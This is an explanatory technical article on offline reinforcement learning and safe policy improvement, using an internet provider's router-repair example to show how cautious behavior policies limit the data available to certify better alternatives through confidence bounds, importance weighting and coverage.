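# How cautious deployment narrows the data needed to certify better behavior

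## How avoiding an action leaves its value unknown

Many automated systems repeatedly make the same kind of decision, such as which search results to show, which loan applications to approve, or which treatment to suggest. Each decision leaves a record of the situation, the action and the outcome, which engineers use to improve later decisions. These records don't show what would have happened if the system had taken a different action. So a system that avoids an action for lack of data gathers no further data on it, and the action can stay out of use for as long as the system runs, whether it is good or bad. This caution is often sensible, but it also limits the evidence available, a loss that is easy to overlook because it never appears in the records.

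A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each situation. *Offline reinforcement learning* means learning to act from recorded data alone. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, distinguish the *behavior policy*, which was in use when the data were recorded, from the *target policy*, whose performance someone wants to know. The two usually differ, since the aim is to learn from one policy's records how another would perform. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, recommends offline reinforcement learning for fields such as healthcare and autonomous driving, where running an unqualified policy is risky or expensive. The data can come from logging normal operations, as Jiang and Xie note, so nobody has to change how they make decisions, but such data cover only what happens in normal operations.

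### A worked example

Suppose an internet provider's software handles reports of faulty routers. It can restart the router remotely or reinstall the firmware, the program built into the device. Restarting is the safe action. It fixes 60% of faults, and the provider knows this well because it has tried restarting 10,000 times and fixed the fault 6,000 times. Reinstalling would fix 70% of faults, but the provider has tried it only ten times and fixed the fault five times.

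The software currently always restarts. This is both the behavior policy and the *baseline*, the policy in use that a new policy must match or beat. The target policy is to always reinstall. The provider would like to switch only if it can be fairly sure of not making things worse, a problem researchers call safe policy improvement. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) requires that a new policy be adopted only if it is certified, with high probability, to outperform the baseline.

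An average over ten trials can lie a long way from the true rate, so the provider needs a figure that allows for luck. Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963, supplies one. For n independent trials whose outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the true rate is at least

observed rate − √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

with probability at least 1 − δ. (The version in Jiang and Xie has ln(2/δ) because it limits the error in both directions. A provider that only wants a floor can use the one-sided form.) For 95% confidence δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. With ten trials the amount to subtract is √(3/20), or 0.39, which leaves a lower bound of about 0.11 for reinstalling. For restarting, with 10,000 trials, the amount is only 0.012 and the bound is 0.588.

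A *certificate* is a lower bound that exceeds a stated threshold. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), the user chooses the threshold and the confidence level, and the algorithm limits the probability of returning a policy that performs below the threshold. The natural threshold here is 60%, and the lower bound of 0.11 is far below it.

Suppose the software always uses the action with the higher lower bound. It restarts, and the next day it compares the two bounds and restarts again. After another 10,000 restarts, the bound for restarting has risen slightly to 0.591. The bound for reinstalling is still 0.11, and it can't change under this rule, because the software never reinstalls and n stays at ten.

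*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes a typical rule that selects the policy with the highest lower confidence bound, or keeps the current policy if no bound exceeds its value. In the paper's test on Mountain Car, a standard simulated driving task, less cautious versions of the rule gained more value because the candidate policy was mostly good. With a worse candidate, they would have been more dangerous.

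The action fails the test mainly because ten trials are too few, and the rule prevents the provider from collecting more. The provider also had some bad luck, since an action that works 70% of the time produces five or fewer successes in ten only about 15% of the time. But even nine cures out of ten would have given a bound of only 0.51. Ten trials can clear 60% only with a perfect score, which a 70% action achieves less than 3% of the time. A sharper bound, made for yes-or-no outcomes, would help a little. It gives 0.22 for five out of ten and lets nine out of ten pass, but a 70% action would still fail the test about 85% of the time.

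Choosing by the lowest value consistent with the data is called pessimism. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) analyze a two-action problem like this, with a few initial samples of each action. They prove that under certain conditions pessimistic choosers have a real chance of never choosing the better action. If the software instead chooses by the highest value consistent with the data, reinstalling scores 0.89 and restarting 0.61, so it tries reinstalling. This is a form of *exploration*, which means taking an action partly to learn what it does.

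### What the missing trials would cost

The lower bound has to come within ten percentage points of a 70% success rate, which takes about 150 trials, because √(3/2n) falls to 0.10 when n is about 150. A fresh batch of 150 reinstalls with 105 cures would raise the bound to just past 60%.

| Action and record | Observed rate | 95% lower bound | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart, 6,000 of 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.588 | 0.612 |
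| Reinstall, 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.113 | 0.887 |
| Reinstall, 35 of 50 | 0.70 | 0.527 | 0.873 |
| Reinstall, 105 of 150 | 0.70 | 0.600 | 0.800 |
| Reinstall, 75 of 150 | 0.50 | 0.400 | 0.600 |

The figure of 150 is a rough guide. If the provider pools the new trials with the unlucky first ten, it needs about 188 in total. Even when the true rate is 70%, a batch of 150 will show a rate below 70% roughly half the time, so a provider that wants an 80% chance of certification needs about 260. The sharper yes-or-no bound would reduce these numbers considerably.

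The provider doesn't know that the true rate is 70%. If it were 50%, 150 reinstalls would cure about 75 faults where restarting would have cured 90, so the experiment would lose about 15 cures. The trials would still be useful, because 75 cures in 150 trials bring the upper bound down to just under 60%, which is good evidence that reinstalling is worse. If the true rate is 70%, the trials gain about 15 cures, and switching afterwards gains another 100 for every thousand faults. The number of trials limits how many cures the provider can lose by testing, but if reinstalling is better, never testing it loses more cures as the software handles more faults.

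The lower-bound rule evaluates each decision separately, so it does not count the benefit to later customers of what the provider would learn from a trial. For the next customer alone, restarting is the better-supported choice, and the same is true for the customer after that.

A provider running such a trial will want to check the bound as results arrive and stop once it passes 60%. The inequality above isn't valid for repeated checks, because its 5% risk of error applies to a single check at a sample size fixed beforehand. Each further check gives the bound another opportunity to pass 60% by chance. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, measured this problem in simulated surveys where the true effect was zero. They applied an ordinary 5% test after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. In about 35% of the simulations, the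 result was statistically significant at least once.

The remedy is a stricter bound that holds at every sample size at once. Statisticians call a series of such bounds a confidence sequence. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple method that divides the permitted error among all possible checks, allotting 6δ/(π²n²) to the check after trial n. These shares add up to δ, so the total risk stays at 5% however often anyone checks. Allowing a check after every trial in this way raises the number of trials required by the one-sided formula from 150 to about 850. A provider that schedules only ten checks can give each a tenth of the error and needs about 265 trials. Sawarni and colleagues make the same division when they test several candidate policies on one dataset, since each extra candidate adds another chance of a lucky result.

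But continuous checking allows testing to stop early when the action turns out much better than expected. If reinstalling cured 90% of faults, even the 850-trial method would certify it after about 66 trials. In survey simulations by Molitor and colleagues, stopping early often cut the planned sample by more than a quarter.

### Worse, unproven, and unprovable

Five cures out of ten are not enough for the provider to show that reinstalling is worse than restarting. The upper bound on reinstalling's cure rate would have to be below 60%, and it is 89%.

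We can conclude from the data only that reinstalling is not known to be better. The lower bound is under 60%, so there is no certificate. The same would be true of a bad action or of a good one with few trials.

As long as the software follows its present rule, no evidence will ever show that reinstalling is better, even if reinstalling would cure 95% of faults. This follows from the behavior policy and has almost nothing to do with firmware. More of the same data cannot help, because it would only record more restarts. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity and distinguish it from sampling error, which shrinks as records accumulate. The provider could truthfully report that no alternative has beaten its current policy in ten years of operation, but the rule made any other result almost impossible.

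Even people trained in statistics often treat "not shown to be better" as "no better". Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, warns that many biologists treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect, although conventional significance tests can only provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* found that, of 278 claims in abstracts that rested on non-significant results, 174 (63%) presented the result as evidence of no effect and only 71 (26%) used formally correct wording.

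Those studies could have used a larger sample, but running a deployed system for longer yields no data on an action it has stopped taking. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) describes this problem in search engines that learn offline. Because the deployed policy never changes, users may never see some potentially excellent rankings, and the system would then have no clicks on them to learn from. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) reports that a method that guaranteed safety from logged data alone rarely chose new actions, even when the policy that produced the log performed badly.

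### When caution is worth its price

The estimate that the trial would lose 15 cures assumes that a failed reinstall does no more harm than a failed restart. But an interrupted installation can leave a router permanently dead. If that happened once in 100 reinstalls, a trial of 150 would have about a 78% chance of destroying at least one router, which would barely change the success rate. Even if all 150 reinstalls went by without a dead router, the provider could say with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 2%. A trial large enough to certify better average performance can therefore be far too small to rule out a rare disaster.

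Routers are replaceable, but for a surgical robot or a self-driving car the same arithmetic strongly favors restraint. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, observe that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees essentially rely on trying every behavior, which works only if later successes can make up for early mistakes. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. No learning method can guarantee a good result there without some further assumption or outside help. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, point out that harm can also end learning, because operators must take an agent offline if it violates safety constraints, and it then gathers no more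 data.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, model a system that meets a series of situations. In each one it either abstains, for a reward of zero, or acts, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. Abstaining reveals nothing about what acting would have brought. The less familiar the situation, the worse the result of acting may be. They measure performance by regret, the total shortfall against the best choice in every round. They prove that if very unfamiliar situations are common enough, a system that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret from that one decision.

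Their other theorem concerns a system that faces only situations far from familiar ones. Acting might bring a reward of 1 each time or a loss that grows with the number of rounds, T, and the system can find out which only by acting. Acting even once risks a loss proportional to T, while always abstaining risks forgoing a total reward of T. No algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T, and Liaw and Plaut conclude that such a system should always abstain, although it will then never learn whether that was right. When some situations are close to familiar ones, acting in those carries limited risk and gives information about neighboring cases. For situations drawn from any fixed distribution, their cautious algorithm then brings the average regret per round down toward zero.

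## What recorded decisions can and cannot certify

Suppose the internet provider's software reinstalled the firmware for a random 1% of faults instead of always restarting the router. Its records would then contain some evidence about reinstalling, which the provider could use to estimate how well always reinstalling would work. Researchers call this *off-policy evaluation*, which means estimating a target policy's performance from data recorded under a different policy. It is simplest when each decision has no effect on later situations, as here, and much harder when it does.

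### Weighting the records

Write π(a|x) for the probability that the target policy takes action a in situation x, and μ(a|x) for the same probability under the behavior policy. Let q(x,a) be the average reward for that action in that situation. In any situation x, the target policy can expect a reward of

Σ π(a|x) · q(x,a)

where the sum runs over the possible actions. The policy's value is the average of this quantity over all the situations that arise. The provider can't read it off the records, because the behavior policy chose the actions with different probabilities. But multiplying and dividing each term by μ(a|x) leaves the sum unchanged:

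Σ μ(a|x) · [π(a|x) / μ(a|x)] · q(x,a)

This is an average over the actions that the behavior policy takes, with each reward multiplied by the ratio in brackets. The provider can estimate it from n records as

(1/n) Σ wᵢrᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ|xᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the reward in record i and wᵢ is that record's *importance weight*. If the software reinstalls for one fault in 100 and the target policy would always reinstall, each recorded reinstall has a weight of 100 and represents 100 faults. Each recorded restart has a weight of zero, because the target policy would never restart.

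The division requires μ(a|x) to be above zero wherever π(a|x) is. The *support* of the data is the set of situation-action pairs that the behavior policy has a positive chance of recording. If the target policy takes an action outside the support, no record contains that pair, and its term drops out of the estimate without warning.

The formula must use the probability with which the software randomly chose the action. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (Li, 2026), a study of how software agents choose between tools, distinguishes this probability from a model's confidence. If a program is 99% confident in restarting and therefore always restarts, it will never record a reinstall.

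Many deployed systems have such gaps. In *DOLCE*, Tamano (2025) attributes them to hard eligibility rules and safety constraints, such as clinical guidelines that rule out a treatment for certain patients. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) treats a behavior policy with no randomness as a realistic case in which existing methods cannot evaluate untried actions.

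### How many decisions a trial takes

If reinstalls make up 1% of decisions, 1,000 records contain about ten of them. If seven succeed, the estimated success rate for always reinstalling is 7 × 100 / 1,000, or 0.70. With six successes, it would be 0.60. The estimate is therefore as unsteady as an average of ten outcomes, even though the provider has 1,000 records.

The *effective sample size* expresses this as a number:

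(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Ten records with a weight of 100 and 990 with a weight of zero have an effective sample size of 1,000² / 100,000, or 10. A target policy that reinstalls for a random half of faults has an effective sample size of about 40. One that reinstalls for only 5% has about 860, because it mostly does what the software already does. This similarity makes the policy easier to evaluate but also limits its benefit. If reinstalling is ten percentage points better than restarting, the policy could gain at most half a point over always restarting.

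The trial of 150 reinstalls described earlier takes longer the more rarely the software reinstalls.

| Share of faults that get a reinstall | Reinstalls in 1,000 records | Decisions needed for 150 reinstalls |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 300 |
| 10% | 100 | 1,500 |
| 1% | 10 | 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 150,000 |
| 0% | 0 | No number is enough |

These figures are averages. After 15,000 decisions at 1%, the provider has only about an even chance of having reached 150 reinstalls. For a 95% chance, it needs about 17,000 decisions, which take nearly six months at 100 faults a day.

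The 150 reinstalls risk the same loss of about 15 cures whether they take two days or six months, so a low rate doesn't reduce the trial's total risk. Spreading them out limits the harm on any one day and gives the provider time to stop, but it also delays the switch if reinstalling is better.

### Uncertainty that more records cannot reduce

A target policy might make 70% of its choices within the support of the data, with rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose these choices contribute 0.5 to its value. The other 30% are actions that the behavior policy never took in those situations, so the target policy's value could be anywhere from 0.5, if they all fail, to 0.8, if they all succeed.

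Suppose the baseline scores 0.6 and the new policy could score anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8, depending on how often its untried choices succeed. Those choices would need to succeed only one time in three for the new policy to match the baseline. However likely that may seem, nobody can certify the new policy as better, because the data contain no evidence about how often those choices succeed.

The figure of 0.5 is an estimate with some sampling error, but the range from 0.5 to 0.8 reflects ambiguity, and more records from the same behavior policy would not narrow it. The survey *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) argues that a range is the correct answer in such cases and that it is a mistake to report a bound as if it were a single estimate.

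An improvement can sometimes be certified despite missing support. If the supported choices had contributed 0.65, the policy would beat the baseline even if all the untried choices failed. The difference between two policies can also be determined exactly even when neither policy's value can. Li considers two policies that take the same unsupported action in some situations. That action adds the same amount to both values, so it cancels in the difference. A new policy can therefore keep the baseline's choice wherever data are missing and change only choices that the data cover. In Li's five test runs with missing support, this made the difference measurable every time, but sampling error still kept the lower bounds from certifying an improvement.

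A large effective sample size does not rule out ambiguity. If the target policy agrees with the behavior policy in 70% of situations and takes an untried action in the rest, then of 1,000 records, 700 have a weight of one and 300 have a weight of zero. The effective sample size is 700, which looks adequate.

The average weight is a better check. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that the expected average weight and the share of the target policy's choices that lack support add up to one. Here the average is 0.7, which indicates that 30% of those choices lack support. The check needs many records, though. With random reinstalls at 1%, a batch of 1,000 decisions with seven reinstalls instead of the expected ten also has an average weight of 0.7, even though no choices lack support.

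### What goes wrong when support is missing

The importance-weighted estimator counts every unsupported action as worth zero. Sachdeva and colleagues show that its error then equals the reward it leaves out. Whether the estimate is pessimistic or optimistic depends on how the outcomes are scored. If a cure scores 1 and a failure 0, the estimator treats untried actions as failures and puts the policy above at 0.5, the bottom of the range. If a cure scores 0 and a failure −1, it treats the same actions as cures and gives −0.2, which is 0.8 on the original scale and the top of the range.

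This can lead an algorithm that searches for the policy with the highest estimated reward to choose a bad one. The paper gives an example with rewards between −1 and 0, a good policy worth −0.1 and a bad one worth −0.7. If the bad policy makes 60% of its choices outside the support, up to 0.6 of its 0.7 loss goes unrecorded, and it can appear as good as the other. The algorithm may then choose it even with unlimited data. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss is at least the full range of rewards multiplied by the largest unsupported share of any policy under consideration, so a single candidate with a large unsupported share is enough to cause the problem.

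One of three remedies is to forbid unsupported actions. This removes the error but also rules out any good action that the behavior policy never took. The software must also work out, for every decision, what the behavior policy might have done. After several rounds of retraining, it must do this for the whole series of earlier policies.

Another approach is to fill in the missing rewards. The cautious version assigns the lowest possible reward, on the grounds that designers often leave out actions they expect to do badly. Another version predicts the missing rewards with a model fitted to the records. *Doubly robust* estimators combine such a model with importance weights, using the recorded outcomes to correct the model's errors. Li found that this correction can help or hurt. On simulated office tasks, the model alone had an average error of 0.014, compared with 0.027 for the doubly robust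 estimate. When conditions changed, the model's error rose to 0.095, while the doubly robust estimate's error was 0.023. But if an action has no records, there are no outcomes to correct the model with, so its doubly robust estimate is just the model's prediction.

The remaining remedy is to consider only policies that rarely take unsupported actions, using the average weight to limit how often they do. If a policy takes unsupported actions at most 10% of the time, the ambiguity in its value is at most a tenth of the range of rewards.

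Sachdeva and colleagues tested these remedies on simulated decision logs made from labeled images and credit-card records. They removed support by setting every probability below 1% to zero. Because they had the complete data, they could score any policy exactly.

- Forbidding unsupported actions did poorly. The authors suspect that it often removed the best actions, and it benefited least from extra data.
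- Predicting the missing rewards usually beat assuming the worst, but performance fell substantially when the researchers gave the model fewer input features.
- Restricting the policies worked well throughout and did not depend on a model. On the images, it chose the right label about 88% of the time with 43% of actions unsupported, and about 85% with 81% unsupported.

These results show how good the learned policies were, which the researchers could check against the true labels. A provider with only its own records can't make that check, so a policy learned this way may be good and still lack a certificate.

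### Narrowing the range with assumptions

An engineer may have reason to think that an action works about equally well in similar situations. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, use this idea to bound a policy's value. They divide the value into a part that the records identify and a part that the records don't. For the second part, they assume Lipschitz smoothness, meaning that an action's average outcome changes by at most L for each unit of distance between situations.

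If an action succeeds 70% of the time in a recorded situation, its success rate in an unrecorded one at distance d must then lie between 0.7 − Ld and 0.7 + Ld. Every recorded situation gives such a range, and the analyst keeps the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. The range for one unrecorded situation can't narrow the range for another, so the calculation stays quick even with many records.

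In the earlier example, suppose each untried choice is 0.2 away from a recorded situation in which the same action succeeded 70% of the time.

| Assumed L | Success rate of untried choices | Value of the policy | Certain to beat 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.68 to 0.74 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.65 to 0.77 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.30 to 1.00 | 0.59 to 0.80 | No |
| No limit | 0 to 1.00 | 0.50 to 0.80 | No |

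The policy beats the baseline as long as L is at most about 1.8. Khan and colleagues recommend using the method to find how smooth the outcomes would have to be to justify the decision, then asking whether that much smoothness is plausible.

They tried it on records from Yahoo's front page, where the company had shown articles at random. The researchers kept only the records consistent with a more selective policy, which withheld some articles from users who seemed unlikely to click. They then evaluated four less selective policies, for which between 4.3% and 16.8% of the data points lacked support. With L set to 1, the ranges were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than ranges based only on the assumption that clicks lie between 0 and 1, and they narrowed most for the policies with the fewest unsupported data points. The researchers checked these methods against the discarded random data. A fitted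 model used without bounds overestimated the policies' click rates, while the ranges for larger values of L consistently overlapped the confidence interval from the random data.

The records sometimes show that L is too small. On a dataset about yeast proteins with L set to 1, the range contained the true value in 41% of trials with 1,000 records and in almost none with 2,000, because the fitted outcomes already varied more than the assumption allowed and no valid range existed. With L at 5 and 10,000 records, the range contained the true value in 98% of trials. But an L of 5 assumes very little, since it allows two cases that differ by 0.2 on a single feature to have entirely different outcomes.

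The records cannot reveal the more dangerous error, because outcomes may vary smoothly wherever there are records and change abruptly where there are none. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the records can set only a minimum for L, and that any choice above it rests on judgment. This matters most when a safety rule created the gap. If engineers banned reinstalling on routers with damaged memory, they expected something different to happen there, which is a reason to doubt smoothness in those cases. The method also needs some records of the same action. If the software has never reinstalled anything, the range stays at 0 to 1.

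The ranges account for ambiguity but only loosely for sampling error. Even with no smoothness assumption, the range in the yeast test contained the true value only 75% of the time with 1,000 records. The paper leaves constructing proper confidence intervals under smoothness to future work, so the method alone does not certify better behavior.

Policies without randomness can still produce usable comparisons if they switch actions at a cutoff. Suppose the software restarts routers under five years old and reinstalls on older ones. Routers just on either side of the cutoff are nearly alike, so the difference in their cure rates shows the effect of restarting rather than reinstalling at that age. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) builds an estimator on such cases. Evaluating policies that differ far from the cutoff requires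 assuming that the difference in results between two actions is the same in every situation. Without that assumption, the comparison holds only near the cutoff, which may be enough to evaluate a policy that moves the cutoff slightly. The paper applies the method to coupons at Mercari, an online marketplace, and predicts that offering coupons to more customers would raise revenue by more than the coupons cost.

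Tamano instead uses earlier information about each case. A patient's condition today may rule out a drug, even though some patients who looked similar last week later received it. Weighting by last week's condition restores some support. The estimate is unbiased only if the outcome model's error does not depend on today's condition, given last week's condition and the action. This is a strong assumption when doctors withhold the drug because of today's condition.

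### Lower bounds as a test for deployment

A certificate requires a lower bound, and importance weights make a tight one hard to obtain. With reinstalls at 1%, each weighted reward is either 0 or 100, so Hoeffding's inequality subtracts 100 times as much as it would for ordinary rewards. Reducing that amount to ten percentage points would take about 1.5 million decisions. Using a bound based on the observed spread of the weighted rewards reduces this to about 67,000. The table's figure of 15,000 comes from averaging rewards over the reinstalls alone, which works here because every fault had the same chance of a reinstall.

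Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, faced a worse version of this problem because they evaluated whole sequences of decisions, where the weights multiply at each step. In their test on Mountain Car, the simulated driving task, a weighted outcome could in principle reach about 2.5 billion, although the largest of the 100,000 they observed was around 316. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 for a true value that had to lie between 0 and 1.

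Their solution is to cap the weighted outcomes. Lowering the largest values can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one, and the cap greatly reduces the range. They use a twentieth of the data to choose the cap and the rest to compute the bound, since choosing both from the same records would invalidate the guarantee. On the Mountain Car data, where the average was 0.191, this gave a lower bound of 0.154. (Capping would not help with the routers, because every reinstall has the same weight.)

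The bound stays valid when support is missing. Thomas and colleagues scale outcomes so that the worst possible is zero, so unrecorded sequences count as the worst case. Missing support can therefore keep a good policy from passing the test, but it can't cause a bad one to pass.

Another test of the method used a simulator of online advertising built from a large company's data. The new policy earned about 12% more clicks than the old one. It took two million sequences of up to 20 advertisements each to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better, and the lower bound on its performance then barely exceeded the old policy's performance. Three million more sequences raised the guaranteed gain to about 5%. The company could gather that much data because its website had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, but a hospital could not.

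*High Confidence Policy Improvement* turns the bound into a complete deployment test. The algorithm uses a fifth of the records to search for one promising policy and the rest to test it. Testing on separate records removes any advantage the policy gained by luck during the search. If the lower bound reaches the user's threshold, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", which means only that this policy did not pass on these records.

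The paper compares three kinds of lower bound. The capped bound has an exact guarantee if the environment stays the same. On Mountain Car, it certified improvements with 900 recorded runs, or 400 with a more careful search for candidates, but it never certified a change with 50. The second bound assumes the average follows a normal distribution. The third uses the *bootstrap*, which resamples the existing records many times and measures how much the estimate varies. It certified improvements with as few as 50 runs, but its 5% error rate is only approximate. In the tests, all three certified a worse policy far less often than the permitted 5%.

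Repeated tests add to the risk of error here too. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original figure. If each test has an error risk of up to δ, the risk of at least one wrong approval over k tests can be as high as kδ, not 2δ. Ten tests at 5% each could therefore carry a risk of up to 50%.

Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024), in *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, apply bootstrap bounds to a policy that keeps learning as records arrive. After each round of training, they test the policy on new records and deploy it once the lower bound on its performance exceeds the old policy's performance. On Mountain Car, a simulated task, with 300 recorded runs per round, two of their three estimators detected a real improvement by the fourth round, after about 1,200 runs. These two relied partly or wholly on a model of the task.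 The third used only importance weights and did not detect the improvement within ten rounds on either Mountain Car or a second simulated task.

With real hospital records of sepsis patients, only one of the three estimators gave a lower bound that eventually rose above the doctors' estimated performance. Nobody could check which estimator was right without treating patients. The researchers also had too few records to use fresh ones in each round, so even the bound that passed lost part of its guarantee.

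The bootstrap is especially weak when the alternative is rare. If all ten recorded reinstalls happened to succeed, every new sample drawn from them would show a cure rate of 100%, and the lower bound would also be 100%. An action with no records would never appear in a sample. The bootstrap therefore measures sampling error, though imperfectly when records are few, and does not measure ambiguity. Abdelwahed and colleagues note that its guarantees depend on having enough data and enough coverage, meaning that the situations and actions the target policy would meet appear often enough in the data.

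Later tests often bound the gain over the baseline directly, as Sawarni and colleagues do. This removes much of the noise, because the difference between the two policies is zero wherever they act alike. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) takes the same approach with language models that generate several answers and keep the best. The system generates more than one answer only if the lower bound on the improvement is positive, a guarantee that holds in the limit of large samples. *Hi-CoLA* (2026) uses real operating data to train a controller for flexible bus routes to maximize the lower bound itself, then uses the same bound to decide whether to deploy the controller.

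Certification depends on coverage whichever bound is used. *The Certification Exponent* (2026) studies how quickly a log of conversations can certify a new dialogue policy when someone checks the evidence continuously. For a permitted error probability δ, the number of conversations required is roughly ln(1/δ) divided by a rate that depends on the log and the two policies. Coverage determines whether that rate is zero, finite or infinite. If it is zero, no amount of data is enough at any confidence level. If it is positive and finite, reducing δ from 5% to 1% takes about 50% more data.

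## Why coverage is harder over many steps

So far each decision has been independent, because restarting one customer's router has no effect on the next customer's fault. In many tasks, though, an action changes the situations that follow, as when a treatment given today affects the patient's condition tomorrow. A policy that avoids an action in such a task also avoids the situations it leads to, so the policy's records lack data on large parts of the task.

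Researchers usually model such tasks as a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states (the situations), a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and action. One run through the task is a *trajectory*, and a policy's value is its average total reward per trajectory. When a task has no fixed end, a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less.

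A policy's visit frequency, written d(s,a), measures how often it is in state s and takes action a. In a task with a fixed number of steps, each step has its own frequency. These frequencies depend on both the policy and where its actions lead.

### How small avoidances compound

Suppose the internet provider has a ten-step repair procedure. At each step the software can either continue or stop and send a technician. The target policy always continues, but the behavior policy continues with probability 0.1 at each step. The behavior policy therefore completes all ten steps with probability 0.1¹⁰, or once in ten billion runs.

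| Chance of continuing at each step | Share of runs that finish | Runs needed for 150 completions |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 166 |
| 90% | 35% | 430 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 154,000 |
| 10% | 0.00000001% | 1.5 trillion |

At 100 faults a day, the 50% policy would need about four years to record 150 completions, and the 10% policy would need about 41 million years. A 10% chance would be plenty for a single decision. Over many steps, the 10% policy still has complete support, because it has a positive chance of taking every action at every step, but only about one in a million of its runs would get past the sixth step.

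### Weighting runs and using states

Importance weighting extends to trajectories by multiplying the single-step ratios:

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / μ(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_H|s_H) / μ(a_H|s_H)]

where H is the number of steps. Suppose the behavior policy flips a fair coin between two actions and the target policy always takes the first. The ratio is 2 whenever the coin picks the first action, and over 20 steps the weight reaches 2²⁰, or about a million. Only one run in a million matches the target policy throughout, and every other run has a weight of zero.

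Jiang and Xie bound the error of this estimate. If no single-step ratio exceeds C, the error is at most about

V_max · √( Cᴴ · ln(1/δ) / n )

where V_max is the largest possible total reward and n is the number of runs. The number of runs needed for a given accuracy therefore grows in proportion to Cᴴ. This is affordable if the target policy stays very close to the behavior policy. A ratio of 1.05 over 20 steps gives a factor of only 2.7.

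Jiang and Xie then consider a task with a single state, to which both actions always return. With the same coin-flipping policy, 1,000 runs of 20 steps contain about 10,000 trials of each action, enough to estimate the first action's average reward to within about 0.012. The target policy's total reward is 20 times that average, so it can be estimated without a run in which the coin picked the first action 20 times in a row.

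This works because the earlier history doesn't affect what follows from a state. The start of one run can be joined to the end of another that passed through the same state. The usual tool for doing so is a *value function*, Q(s,a), which is the average total reward from taking action a in state s and following the target policy afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r + γ · (average of Q over the next state and the target policy's action there)

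where r is the immediate reward. Engineers can check a candidate value function against every recorded step, whichever run the step came from.

Joining runs is valid only if the state includes everything that affects what happens next. If routers overheat after several repair attempts and the software doesn't record temperature, a step that works early in one run may fail late in another. Weighting whole trajectories remains valid even then. Joining runs also doesn't help much with the ten-step repair, because hardly any run contains the last steps. Joining would help if technicians sometimes started at step six, since their records could supply the second half.

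### The concentrability coefficient

The *concentrability coefficient* measures how well the data cover a target policy when states are taken into account:

C_π = largest value of d_π(s,a) / d_D(s,a)

Here d_π is how often the target policy visits a state and action, and d_D is how often the data contain them. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) calculate the ratio separately at each step and take the largest as the coefficient. In the one-state task the coefficient is 1/0.5, or 2, compared with a weight of a million for whole runs. In the ten-step repair the coefficient is ten billion. If the target policy ever visits a state and action that the data never contain, the coefficient is infinite.

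For one method based on the Bellman equation, Jiang and Xie prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in a policy's estimated value is at most about

V_max / (1−γ) · √( C_π · ln(|F|/δ) / n )

- n is now the number of recorded steps. Halving the error takes four times as many.
- C_π multiplies the data required. A policy with a coefficient of 100 needs 100 times as many records as one with a coefficient of 1.
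- |F| is the number of candidate value functions. Because of the logarithm, even a very large set of candidates adds only moderately to the data required.
- 1/(1−γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter, or 20 when γ is 0.95. It appears because small errors in predicting each step add up over a run.

The number of steps no longer appears as an exponent, but it can still make C_π enormous, as in the ten-step repair. The bound omits a constant, so it shows how the data requirement grows but can't serve as a certificate by itself. A certificate would also require knowing C_π. The provider can calculate this coefficient for a single decision from the probabilities in its log, but over many steps it depends on which states the target policy would reach, which the provider generally doesn't know.

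The bound also assumes *Bellman completeness*, which means that putting any candidate value function into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation gives a function that is also a candidate. Realizability, the weaker condition that the candidates include the true value function, is not enough. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result in which a standard fitting method diverged despite unlimited data and a one-parameter model that contained the exact answer. Adding candidates can also break completeness, so a more flexible model isn't necessarily safer.

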